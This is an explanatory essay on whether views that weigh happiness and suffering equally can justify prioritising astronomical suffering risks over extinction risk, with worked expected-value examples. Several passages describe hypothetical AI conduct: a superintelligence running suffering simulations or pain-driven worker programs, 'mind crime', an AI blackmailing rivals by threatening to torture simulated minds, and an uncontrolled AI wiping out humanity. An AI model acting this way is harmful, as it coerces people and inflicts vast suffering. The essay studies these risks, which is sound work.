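# Can Ethical Views That Weigh Happiness and Suffering Equally Justify Prioritizing Astronomical Suffering Risks?

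## What the question is and how the two kinds of risk are compared

S-risks, short for suffering risks, are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Most scenarios involve advanced artificial intelligence, the settlement of space, or both, since these could multiply the number of beings able to feel. Most people who work on preventing s-risks believe that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might agree that s-risks are terrible but still work on something else, usually preventing human extinction. The question is whether such a person also has reason to put s-risks first.

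Suffering on this scale could arise without anyone intending it. In the introductory talk *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) described an AI with a goal unrelated to suffering, such as making paperclips, that runs simulations full of minds able to suffer, or builds worker programs that learn through something like pain. Digital minds (computer-based minds that may be able to feel) might also suffer unnoticed, because the earliest of them might have no way to communicate. Two parties in a conflict can also cause suffering that both of them dislike. Daniel put the severity at roughly that of factory farming, but with far more victims.

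### The moral views involved

Both sides of the debate usually accept longtermism, which Baumann (2020) describes in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* as the view that today's actions matter mostly through their effects on the very long-run future. Todd illustrates the reasoning in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* by supposing one generation a century for 100 million years, or a million future generations. He then compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive now count, but enormously worse if everyone who could have lived afterwards counts too.

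That gap is why longtermists worry about extinction risk, the risk that humanity and its successors cease to exist. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) defines this catastrophe as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She specifies premature extinction because every species dies out eventually, and she doesn't limit the definition to humans because intelligent, sentient descendants could carry on in our place. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers permanent failures that leave survivors, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends.

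Human extinction and mass suffering can also happen together. *Risks of astronomical suffering*, an online reference entry, gives the example of an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. In the comparison below, "extinction" means a future with no Earth-originating minds, so a case like this counts as an s-risk.

The best-known view that counts happiness and suffering equally is classical utilitarianism. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, classical utilitarians hold that people should maximize total happiness minus total suffering. Their theory includes the total view, on which a new happy life improves the world just as extra happiness for an existing person does. Extinction is so bad on this view because all the happy lives it prevents count as a loss.

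Since nobody knows how the future will go, a utilitarian has to compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The textbook's example is a choice between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 50% chance of saving 150. The first option has the higher expected value, at 100 lives compared with 75.

Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who has written on negative utilitarianism, points out that a person can care as much about promoting happiness as about reducing suffering without accepting the rest of classical utilitarianism. In this report, a "symmetric view" is any ethical view on which a unit of happiness counts as much in favor of an outcome as a unit of suffering counts against it.

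Suffering-focused ethics contrasts with symmetric views. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses the name for views that give "primary or particular importance" to preventing suffering, and notes that most of them allow other things to matter too. Some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, while others give suffering only slightly more weight than happiness. This difference in weight can be expressed as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. A symmetric view has a rate of one to one, while at a rate of ten to one, ten units of happiness exactly offset one unit of suffering.

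### Two definitions of an s-risk

The phrase "suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history" leaves open how much happiness might exist alongside the suffering. Writers on the subject have made different assumptions about this, and the difference matters a lot for a view that weighs happiness and suffering equally.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of an event that brings about cosmically significant amounts of suffering. "Significant" means significant relative to the expected future suffering that people today can influence. Happiness does not affect whether an event qualifies. Their example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones.

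That future is horrific by any ordinary standard, since its unhappy beings outnumber the people now alive by more than a thousand trillion to one. But it also contains ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. If each unhappy being suffers as intensely as each happy being enjoys life, a classical utilitarian values this future at 10³⁵ minus 10²⁵, which is 99.99999999% of what it would be worth with no suffering in it. If each unhappy life were a million times as bad as each happy life is good, the loss would still be only one part in ten thousand. Althaus and Gloor reached the same conclusion, that the event is an s-risk but not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would be better if those beings were happy too.

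With the same numbers and equal intensities, preventing the event for certain is worth 10²⁵ units on a symmetric view. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten billion is worth just as much if survival leads to this future.

The other definition covers only outcomes worse than human extinction. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in its 2022 profile *‘S-risks’* that people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes of this kind. On a symmetric view, such an outcome has a negative total, so it is worse than nothing even without extra weight on suffering. Daniel's talk describes a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. This universe meets the first definition because it contains suffering on a cosmic scale. It does not meet the second because, if the intensities match, its total value is still half that of a wholly happy universe.

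How likely s-risks are depends heavily on the definition. On the broad one, 80,000 Hours thinks the future will very likely contain some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen so far, because there may be so many more individuals. On the narrow one, which covers only outcomes worse than extinction, it guesses that s-risks are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. This is part of its stated reason for concentrating on extinction. 80,000 Hours describes both estimates as guesses. An argument that combines the high probability from the broad definition with the terrible badness from the narrow one is mistaken even if every statement in it is true, because probability and badness must refer to the same set of outcomes. For a symmetric view, the worse-than-extinction outcomes are the natural set to start from, although each unit of suffering in a good future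 still counts equally as something to remove.

### Weighing one risk against the other

Daniel rejected the argument that, because s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is the best thing to do. "Worst" here covers only how many beings an outcome would affect and how badly. The best thing to do also depends on how probable the outcome is and how much anyone can do about it. If s-risks had no chance of happening, or if no work could reduce them, their severity would be no reason to spend a career on them.

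Suppose there are three possible futures: a wonderful one worth +1, extinction worth 0, and a terrible one worth −1, with as much net suffering as the wonderful one has net happiness. If the wonderful future has probability *p* and the terrible one has probability *q*, the expected value is *p* − *q*. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to extinction raises the expected value by 0.01, and so does moving one percentage point from extinction to the wonderful future. Weighing happiness and suffering equally therefore doesn't by itself favour either change. Any reason to prefer one must come from the sizes of the outcomes or from how much probability a given effort can shift.

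Giving suffering extra weight breaks the tie. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the terrible future is worth −10, and lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth ten times as much as raising the wonderful future's probability by one point.

The model overstates the value of preventing extinction because it assumes that survival leads to the wonderful future. People who prevent a pandemic from killing everyone preserve whatever future humanity would have had without the pandemic, which might be splendid, mediocre or dreadful. Althaus and Gloor compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over all the possible futures. Its value is therefore the average value of those futures, some of which are negative.

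*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, expresses the same point as a formula. It sets the value of extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and approximates the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, and *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity does survive. Raising *S* by one percentage point therefore adds 0.01 × *F*. With Forethought's illustrative figure of 10% for *F*, that gain is only a tenth of what it would be if survival guaranteed the best feasible future.

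With this correction the comparison becomes a break-even condition. Work on s-risks does more good than work on extinction if:

> (probability of the terrible outcome removed per unit of effort) × (badness of that outcome)
>
> is greater than
>
> (probability of extinction removed per unit of effort) × (average value of the future, given survival).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the terrible outcome has a badness of 100 and that the future is worth 10 on average if humanity survives. That average could come from a 12% chance of a wonderful future worth +100, a 2% chance of a terrible one worth −100, and an 86% chance of one so modest that its value rounds to zero on this scale. The wonderful futures contribute 12 and the terrible ones subtract 2, which leaves 10.

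Work on s-risks is then better if it removes more than one tenth as much probability as work on extinction does. If a year of one person's work on extinction lowers its probability by one in a million, that work is worth 10 millionths of a unit. A year of work on s-risks is worth more if it lowers the probability of the terrible outcome by more than one in ten million. If the formula uses the best future instead of the average, survival seems to be worth 100, and s-risk work has to remove as much probability as extinction work to be equally valuable.

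That example uses a one-to-one exchange rate between happiness and suffering, so a person with a perfectly symmetric view can favour s-risk work if the facts support it. But if s-risk work reduces the probability of its target outcome by only a hundredth as much as extinction work does, extinction work has ten times the expected value.

The condition assumes that preventing the terrible outcome leaves an empty future. Often the same civilisation would survive without the catastrophe. In the example, the gain would then be about 112 rather than 100, because the future that replaces the terrible one is good on average. The condition also assumes that each project lowers only one of the two risks. Some work on AI safety lowers both, Daniel noted, whereas a disaster shelter helps people survive but, to a first approximation, doesn't affect how the future goes afterwards. For a project that lowers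 both risks, one adds the two products.

Baumann argues that a classical utilitarian choosing what to work on should compare how much suffering extra resources could prevent with how much happiness they could create. This differs from the question people often ask, which is whether the future will hold more happiness than suffering. A future might be overwhelmingly happy while its remaining suffering is easy to prevent, or it might be grim in ways nobody can change.

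The balance of happiness and suffering still matters because it determines the average on the extinction side of the comparison. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz start from the premise that whether preventing extinction is good depends on whether a future with humanity is better than one without it. They add that the answer depends mainly on how strongly an ethical view focuses on avoiding bad things.

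In the example, a higher exchange rate affects the break-even condition in two ways. It makes the terrible outcome worse, and it lowers the average value of survival, because that average includes the terrible futures.

| Happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering | Badness of the terrible outcome | Average value of the future, given survival | Probability s-risk work must remove, as a share of what extinction work removes |
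|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | more than 1/10 |
| 2 | 200 | 8 | more than 1/25 |
| 3 | 300 | 6 | more than 1/50 |
| 6 | 600 | 0 | any amount |
| 10 | 1,000 | −8 | any amount; preventing extinction does harm |

Tripling the weight on suffering lowers the hurdle to a fifth of its size. If suffering counts six times as much as happiness, the two cancel out in the surviving futures, and preventing extinction is worth nothing. A modest extra weight on suffering can therefore decide a comparison that the facts alone would leave open, so it is worth watching for.

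### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe how much probability a year of work removes from either kind of catastrophe. People who compare problems therefore usually split the good done by an extra unit of effort into factors that are easier to guess at. Todd's plain version is to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. The quantitative version is a product of three ratios:

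> good done per extra unit of effort = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in effort) × (% increase in effort per extra unit).

The first ratio is scale, the second is solvability, which most of this literature calls tractability, and the third is neglectedness. As an example of neglectedness, one more researcher increases a field of ten by 10% and a field of ten thousand by 0.01%. When the three ratios are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving good done per unit of effort.

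Suppose that solving either of two problems completely would do 1,000 units of good, so each percent solved is worth 10. For both, a 10% increase in effort solves 1% of the problem. One hundred people work on one problem and ten thousand on the other. Ten new people increase effort in the small field by 10%, which solves 1% of the problem and does 10 units of good. In the large field, the same ten people increase effort by 0.1%, which solves 0.01% and does 0.1 units. Because scale and tractability are equal, a new person does a hundred times as much good in the small field. Real problems are rarely so evenly matched, and how far this reasoning applies to s-risks depends on how many people work in each field and how fast returns diminish.

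The split and the break-even condition are two ways of writing the same comparison. The scale of a risk is its total probability multiplied by what is at stake. Tractability and neglectedness together give the share of that probability that one more unit of effort removes. Suppose, in the invented example, that extinction has a probability of 10%. Its scale is 0.1 × 10, or 1. The terrible futures make up 2% of the remaining 90%, which is a probability of 1.8%, so their scale is 0.018 × 100, or 1.8. With these numbers the two problems are about equally large, and the choice between them depends almost entirely on where an extra person can do more.

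### The one-to-one test

On a symmetric view, any argument for putting s-risks first has to work when a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness.

Baumann divides the case for s-risk work into three premises: longtermism, a focus on suffering, and the claim that the best way to reduce future suffering is to prevent the very worst outcomes. He observes that the focus on suffering can rest on values, such as the belief that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or on facts. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can justify that focus only on factual grounds, by concluding from the evidence that large-scale harm is likely enough, and preventable enough, to come first.

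An argument can give extra weight to suffering without stating a number. If it lists the ways the future might contain vast suffering and concludes from that alone that preventing it is a priority, it in effect gives happiness no weight. Views about creating new people can have the same effect. Many philosophers accept the Asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life does not make it better. Baumann notes that the Asymmetry combined with longtermism could imply a focus on s-risks. The Asymmetry may be a good reason for that focus, but a classical utilitarian cannot appeal to it, because classical utilitarianism counts every happy life that never begins as a loss.

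A symmetric view does not require the worst possible future to be exactly as bad as the best is good. If minds can suffer ten times as intensely as they can enjoy themselves, a future full of agony would be ten times as bad as an equally large future full of joy would be good, even though equal amounts of suffering and happiness still count equally. A symmetric view can also accept that terrible futures are easier to prevent than wonderful ones are to bring about. Both claims are empirical, so evidence could count for or against them.

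An argument can fail the test and still be good. Vinding (2020) argues in *Suffering and happiness* that the supposed symmetry between happiness and suffering is open to question, and a reader who agrees has reasons to work on s-risks that a classical utilitarian lacks.

Knutsson identifies a weakness in the test. Saying that one person's happiness is twice the size of another person's suffering requires a single scale for measuring both across different people. He reports that most writers on the subject doubt that happiness and suffering are measurable to that degree. Without such a scale, any statement about how much joy equals an hour of torture is partly a value judgement. Two people could both claim to use a one-to-one rate, disagree by a factor of a thousand about how bad a given future would be, and be unable to tell whether they disagree about facts or values. The test works well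 on arguments about probability, tractability and neglect, but much less well on the claim that extreme suffering is simply more intense than any happiness.

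## 2002 to 2015: how symmetric views came to put survival first

The case for putting survival first owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A future with more suffering than happiness fits the second part of that definition, so LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* classes s-risks as existential risks.

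The definition therefore covers outcomes of very different value, which Bostrom sorted into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop a far more advanced civilisation. In a "shriek", they do develop one, but it achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things people value. None of the four is specifically for outcomes worse than extinction. Bostrom mentioned that possibility in a parenthesis about a human mind, copied onto a computer, that takes over the world and shapes it to its own taste. In the worst case, he wrote, the result would be "worse than worthless".

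Bostrom also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule treats all such disasters alike. Suppose one policy gives an 80% chance of a wonderful future worth +1 and a 20% chance of extinction, worth 0. Another gives an 81% chance of the wonderful future, a 10% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of a terrible future worth −1. Maxipok favours the second policy because 81% is more than 80%. A classical utilitarian favours the first, which has an expected value of 0.80 against 0.72 for the second. He didn't present Maxipok as an absolute principle, and it works well enough if terrible futures are very unlikely.

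### The argument from astronomical waste

In *Astronomical waste* (2003), Bostrom asked what a utilitarian should think about delays in settling space. He first estimated how many people could live there. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, the total population would be 10²³.

Simulated people would need far less energy. Bostrom used estimates that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. One star could then power 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Even with only biological humans, the loss is about 10¹⁴ potential lives per second.

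On the total view, each of those missing happy lives is a loss. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make technology safer rather than speed it up as much as possible, even though these losses seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom wrote that standard utilitarians "ought to focus all their efforts" on safety, which he defined as the probability that colonisation eventually happens.

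That definition leaves out how the colonists' lives go. Since survival is worth only as much as the average future it leads to, the argument depends on that average being strongly positive.

Bostrom knew he was relying on an assumption of this kind. In 2002 he noted that calling extinction a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. In 2003 he assumed that future lives would be worth living, and called this a weak assumption because people commonly think present lives are. He added that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions.

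In *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he raised his estimate to at least 10⁵⁸ human lives at stake if no aliens have claimed the observable universe. If one teardrop stood for all the joy in one such life, the tears would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He added that it was really important to "make sure these truly are tears of joy".

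### Why people expected the future to be good

Optimists argued that nearly everyone wants happiness and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. They expected better technology to give people more control over both, leading to more happiness and less suffering. For example, people who buy factory-farmed meat want cheap meat, not animal suffering, so a cheaper substitute would give them what they want without the suffering.

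In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Christiano (2013) distinguished two routes to a good future. In the first, people who want good lives for themselves bargain with one another and create a world that is good to live in. In the second, altruists use their influence to make the world better. Christiano thought that altruists would account for most of the value.

Christiano argued, contrary to a common view, that competition would not eliminate altruism, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to acquire and defend resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. He thought competition rewards patience. Patient investors end up with most of the wealth, and people who care about the distant future do the most to shape it. Selfish desires mostly concern the near future, so their influence fades. Christiano guessed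 that a bargain among humanity's long-term interests would produce a world perhaps ten times worse than his own values would, but probably not a thousand times worse.

Christiano thought altruists might create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create huge new populations or to make sure they are happy, and might instead fill space with machines that feel nothing. Since he expected altruism to prevail anyway, he was more concerned with protecting the future from disruption than with changing people's values.

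A commenter asked what would happen if values changed before anyone could build machines that preserved them. Christiano conceded that he had not addressed this. He put the chance that humanity would handle the problem above 50% but below 90%. A later reply, *Should we expect the future to be good*, adds that people with good values might gain disproportionate influence and still fail to make the future go well.

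The point about the 1% also applies to suffering. If a small group that sets out to create happiness can outdo everyone else, so might a small group that sets out to create suffering. For a symmetric view, the optimistic case therefore depends on many more resources being used to create happiness deliberately than to create suffering deliberately.

### Tomasik's warning about space colonisation

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who gives priority to reducing suffering, was much more pessimistic. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019), he described several ways colonisation could multiply suffering even if humans stayed in control.

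One was the spread of wildlife. Settlers might make other planets habitable and stock them with animals, or send out capsules that start life on distant worlds. Tomasik thinks wild animals' lives are full of suffering, since most die in pain soon after birth. He thought making planets habitable might not matter much, because it would take thousands of years and human-level digital minds should arrive within a few hundred.

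He also worried about simulations, because if simulated creatures can feel, their pain is real. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might simulate evolution on many planets to estimate how common different kinds of aliens are, or simulate battles in great detail to plan a war.

Tomasik called a third possibility "suffering subroutines". These are worker programs, like the ones Daniel later described, that learn through something like pain. A large AI might run enormous numbers of them if they were useful and their owners cared more about profit than about the programs' suffering.

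Tomasik argued that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more computation. Suffering would probably increase unless that computation contained extraordinarily little of it. He therefore doubted that humanity could make up for the added suffering by rescuing wild animals on other planets.

Humanity might also prevent suffering by settling space before less compassionate aliens do. Tomasik supposed that human colonisation would cause 0.5 units of suffering and alien colonisation 1 unit. Human colonisation then reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise colonise the same space is above 50%. If there is also a 50% chance that humans lose control to forces as harsh as the aliens, the expected harm of colonisation from Earth rises to 0.75 units and the threshold to 75%. Tomasik found it hard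 to believe that alien colonisation was that likely.

Overall, he gave about a 70% probability that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented. In a footnote he explained that this figure leaves out happiness, which colonisation would plausibly increase as well. A classical utilitarian could therefore accept a probability of 100% and still favour colonisation. The energy argument also leaves out happiness, although more computation could multiply pleasure as easily as pain.

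Tomasik was open about the values behind his priorities. In the forum thread *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, he wrote that he was "more concerned about preventing awful experiences". He said that people who also cared a lot about pleasure should promote the idea of turning matter into as much happiness as possible.

### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap to produce?

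Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considered what would happen if a civilisation produced feelings on purpose. He used "hedonium" for computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware designed to do the same for pain. If a civilisation spent even a modest share of a galaxy's energy on either, the resulting pleasure or pain would far exceed all that of ordinary human and animal life. It would probably also far exceed the feelings of computers built for other purposes, including those on Tomasik's list.

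For a classical utilitarian, the value of such a future is then approximately:

> (energy spent on hedonium × *H*) − (energy spent on dolorium × *D*)

*H* is the pleasure that hedonium produces per joule of energy, and *D* is the pain that dolorium produces per joule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation has a 10% chance of using a galaxy's energy for hedonium and a 1% chance of using it for dolorium. If *H* and *D* are equal, the expected value is 9% of the value of a galaxy full of hedonium. If *D* is ten times *H*, the expected value is zero. If *D* is twenty times *H*, it is −10%, and a classical utilitarian, who gives suffering no extra moral weight, should prefer extinction.

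Shulman expected *H* to equal *D* by default, because pleasure and pain seem to need the same sort of machinery, such as memory, conscious reflection and a connection to decisions. Pain may seem stronger than pleasure in human experience, which Shulman attributed to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's expected number of offspring far more than one act of sex increases it, so natural selection would favor making the injury hurt more than the sex pleases. Designers of hedonium would not face this constraint.

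If Shulman was right, the worst use of a galaxy's energy is about as bad as the best use is good. The future is then good on average as long as people expect moderately more hedonium than dolorium. He thought that even quite weak benevolence, or some people's desire for their own pleasure, could achieve this.

The writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful mental states might also be more common than pleasant ones. He added that pleasure is hard to induce in a brain, whereas stimulating a nerve can cause horrific pain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because this was useful, and that artificial minds need not have the same link.

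Another question in the comments was whether these minds would be connected to the outside world. A mind that wants the world to be a certain way, and has accurate information about it, can be satisfied only if the world is that way, which might take a lot of energy. This matters if a good life requires real friendships or achievements, but much less to a classical utilitarian who counts only how experiences feel, because hedonium needs no information about the outside world.

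In a 2017 reply to Shulman, Knutsson compared the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody can answer without first defining a unit of each. One proposal in the academic literature uses the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure or pain as the unit. But a machine that produced many such differences might not be suffering especially severely. Shulman had appealed to people's choices and to the number of neurons involved, and Knutsson asked how such evidence could show that *H* equals *D*.

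He also pointed out that Shulman had left out the cost of creating the hardware, and that machines for producing pain might be easier or cheaper to build than machines for producing pleasure. A one-off design cost would hardly matter to a civilisation that filled a galaxy with copies, but a higher cost for every copy could matter as much as the cost of energy.

Vinding (2022), in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, questioned whether the best pleasure could match the worst suffering. On some views that go back to Epicurus, pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. If so, hedonium could at most make a mind perfectly content, with no intense joy to weigh against the agony of dolorium. Better engineering could not settle this dispute, because it is about what pleasure is.

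These replies show how little supports any particular ratio, though none shows that pain takes less energy to produce than pleasure. Being unsure about the ratio is different from knowing that it is one to one. Suppose pain is equally likely to take a tenth as much energy as pleasure or ten times as much. If a joule of hedonium counts as 1 unit, a joule of dolorium produces either 10 units or 0.1, an average of 5.05. If a joule of dolorium counts as 1 unit instead, hedonium averages 5.05. The same uncertainty can therefore make either side look about five times more important, depending on the choice of unit.

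Another commenter, Hedonic Treader, considered how much hedonium and dolorium anyone would make. Competition for resources might leave little of either, because making them doesn't help the makers spread. The amounts of both might also rise together. If a powerful group cares deeply about pleasure and pain, its rivals can threaten to create dolorium unless it hands over resources. An agent that doesn't want suffering might then produce it to carry out a threat. This weakens the argument that suffering will be rare because hardly anyone wants it. However, another reader asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common as threats.

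### Mind crime

Sotala and Gloor observe in *Superintelligent AI and Suffering Risks* that most early writing on superintelligent AI treated human extinction as the worst case. The typical scenario was an AI that kills everyone because it is indifferent to them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added a danger he called "mind crime", which brought large-scale digital suffering into mainstream writing on AI risk.

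*Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online reading group that discussed the book in 2014, describes mind crime as an AI's mistreatment of morally significant processes inside its own computations. An AI might simulate people to learn about human psychology and then destroy the simulations. Bostrom imagined trillions of such simulations, with far more victims than any genocide in history. He also suggested that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds as blackmail, much as Hedonic Treader had feared. He did not think simulating a conscious mind was always wrong, because much would depend on what the mind's life was like.

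Bostrom listed mind crime among the "malignant" AI failures, which the guide defines as those that involve human extinction. One participant in the reading group objected that mind crime didn't belong there, because it need not stop humans from living as they please and could easily happen more than once. If so, protecting humanity from extinction would not be enough to prevent mind crime.

Another participant thought its importance depended on the number of minds involved and how badly the AI treated them. If an AI mistreated simulated people early on but stopped once it understood that its own values forbade this, the harm would be large in absolute terms, but he thought the benefits of a good future would outweigh it many times over. Preventing the early suffering might then not be worth even a slight increase in the chance that a hostile AI is developed first. But if the AI continued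 the mistreatment for as long as it existed, he thought the harm might outweigh all the good it ever did.

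## 2016 and 2017: the case from neglect and tractability

The Foundational Research Institute, a small research group that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, made the first attempts to persuade people without suffering-focused values. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote the group's essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* in 2016. Max Daniel gave his talk the following year at a conference for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

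The institute favoured suffering-focused ethics, but all three argued largely from how likely, preventable and neglected s-risks are. These considerations also matter to classical utilitarians. When Althaus and Gloor discussed how much happiness and suffering the future might hold, they counted extreme happiness and extreme suffering as roughly equally important. It is therefore fair to test their argument using a one-to-one exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

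### Survival as a lottery

In Althaus and Gloor's lottery analogy, preventing extinction is like buying more tickets without changing what the tickets contain. A tiny share contain futures that almost anyone would call a utopia. Other good tickets contain vast happiness with some serious suffering, which they compared to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose joy depends on one child's misery. The bad tickets contain suffering on an unprecedented scale.

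Althaus and Gloor wrote that buying tickets is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than one's exchange rate between them. On a symmetric view, any ratio above one is enough. They thought the ratio was above one and "plausibly quite a bit larger", so by their own estimate a classical utilitarian should want humanity to survive.

They added that the median future is less likely to be good, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain enormous amounts of it. Suppose that of 100 lottery tickets, five are worth +100, fifteen are worth 0 and eighty are worth −1. A classical utilitarian would accept a random ticket because the average value is 4.2, even though most of the tickets are bad.

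Althaus and Gloor also considered the objection that if the people who shape the future care about both happiness and suffering, there will be more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. They called this a valid concern and replied that tractability and neglectedness might still favour work on s-risks.

They explained the neglect psychologically. People avoid thinking about horrors, overestimate how likely good events are, and find it more inspiring to work towards a utopia than to study dystopias. Preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to protect themselves and their families, whereas the victims of an s-risk may be strange or tiny minds in the distant future. These biases could make people too optimistic and keep researchers away from the subject. But nobody knows how large this error is, and people who spend years looking for terrible scenarios may come to overrate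 them.

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes a significant shift among longtermists over the last few years towards AI risks other than extinction. Many of those risks, such as a small group seizing power, don't necessarily involve astronomical suffering, so the shift doesn't show that work on s-risks has grown to match.

### Many routes to mass suffering

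Althaus and Gloor thought people underestimate s-risks partly because they judge one scenario at a time. An AI with no concern for suffering might run sentient worker programs, simulate suffering minds or threaten a compassionate rival. It would do any of these for even a slight benefit to its goals. Any one of them could lead to astronomical suffering, so the overall risk may be fairly high even if each scenario is unlikely. Althaus and Gloor cited psychological research in which people judged "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, although it can't be.

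Suppose there are ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a probability of 1%. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If each route instead has a probability of one in a million, the total is only about one in 100,000. A long list of routes therefore does not show that s-risks are likely unless the individual probabilities are large enough.

Having many routes also makes prevention harder. Completely blocking one of the ten 1% routes lowers the total only from 9.6% to 8.6%. *Non-Negligible*, a Center for Reducing Suffering essay about small probabilities, includes the same point that avoiding an s-risk requires avoiding it on every route.

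Prevention is easier if the routes share a cause. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, a later introduction from the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni explicitly assumes that a relatively small set of factors, which people today can influence, accounts for a large part of expected future suffering. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI that nobody controls, all ten routes require one, and each route then has an independent 10% chance. Each still has an overall probability of 1%. The probability of at least one is 10% × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5%, and halving the chance of an uncontrolled AI would halve that probability.

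However, people who want to prevent extinction already work on keeping AI under control. Sharing a cause with extinction makes s-risks easier to prevent, but it also makes the work less neglected. Anyone looking for neglected work has to find measures that help even if control fails, which is part of what Althaus and Gloor meant by "worst-case AI safety".

### How much difference unknown factors make

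Some prominent effective altruists had told Althaus and Gloor privately that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor thought nobody had enough evidence for such an extreme ratio, since the models behind it might be wrong and the most important events might be ones nobody has imagined. They argued that these doubts should move the estimate closer to even odds.

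Suppose someone is 90% confident in a model with a million-to-one ratio of happiness to suffering, and sees a 10% chance of an equally large future divided evenly between the two. On average, about 95% of the future's experience is then happiness and 5% is suffering, so the 10% doubt lowers the ratio from a million to one to 19 to 1.

On a symmetric view, this lowers the value of survival from almost 100% to about 90% of what a wholly happy future would be worth. But it multiplies the expected amount of suffering by about 50,000. If extinction has a probability of 10%, the two problems then compare as follows, with a wholly happy future worth 1:

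| Expected ratio of happiness to suffering | Scale of extinction risk | Scale of all future suffering | Extinction risk is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.000001 = 0.0000009 | about 110,000 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 2 |

With the million-to-one ratio, work on suffering would have to be implausibly effective to compete, but at 19 to 1 the choice depends on tractability and neglectedness. This is the essay's strongest argument for a classical utilitarian to take s-risks seriously, and it doesn't require giving suffering extra weight.

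Moving an optimistic estimate towards even odds can't make the future bad on balance, though. The result also depends on what one expects if the model is wrong. Someone who then expects an almost empty universe, with little happiness or suffering, would keep nearly the original ratio. Nobody can design a targeted measure against a danger that nobody has thought of, so unknown routes add more to the scale of the problem than to what targeted work can achieve.

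### Unintended happiness

Althaus and Gloor admitted in a footnote that an AI that creates worker programs for its own purposes might create happy ones as well as suffering ones, since its goals favor neither. They replied that the expected harm is more likely to outweigh the expected benefit for someone who gives preventing suffering at least some priority over creating happiness.

Someone who holds a symmetric view can't give that reply. If an indifferent process creates equal amounts of happiness and suffering, the two cancel out when they count equally, but the process does net harm if suffering counts 1.1 times as much.

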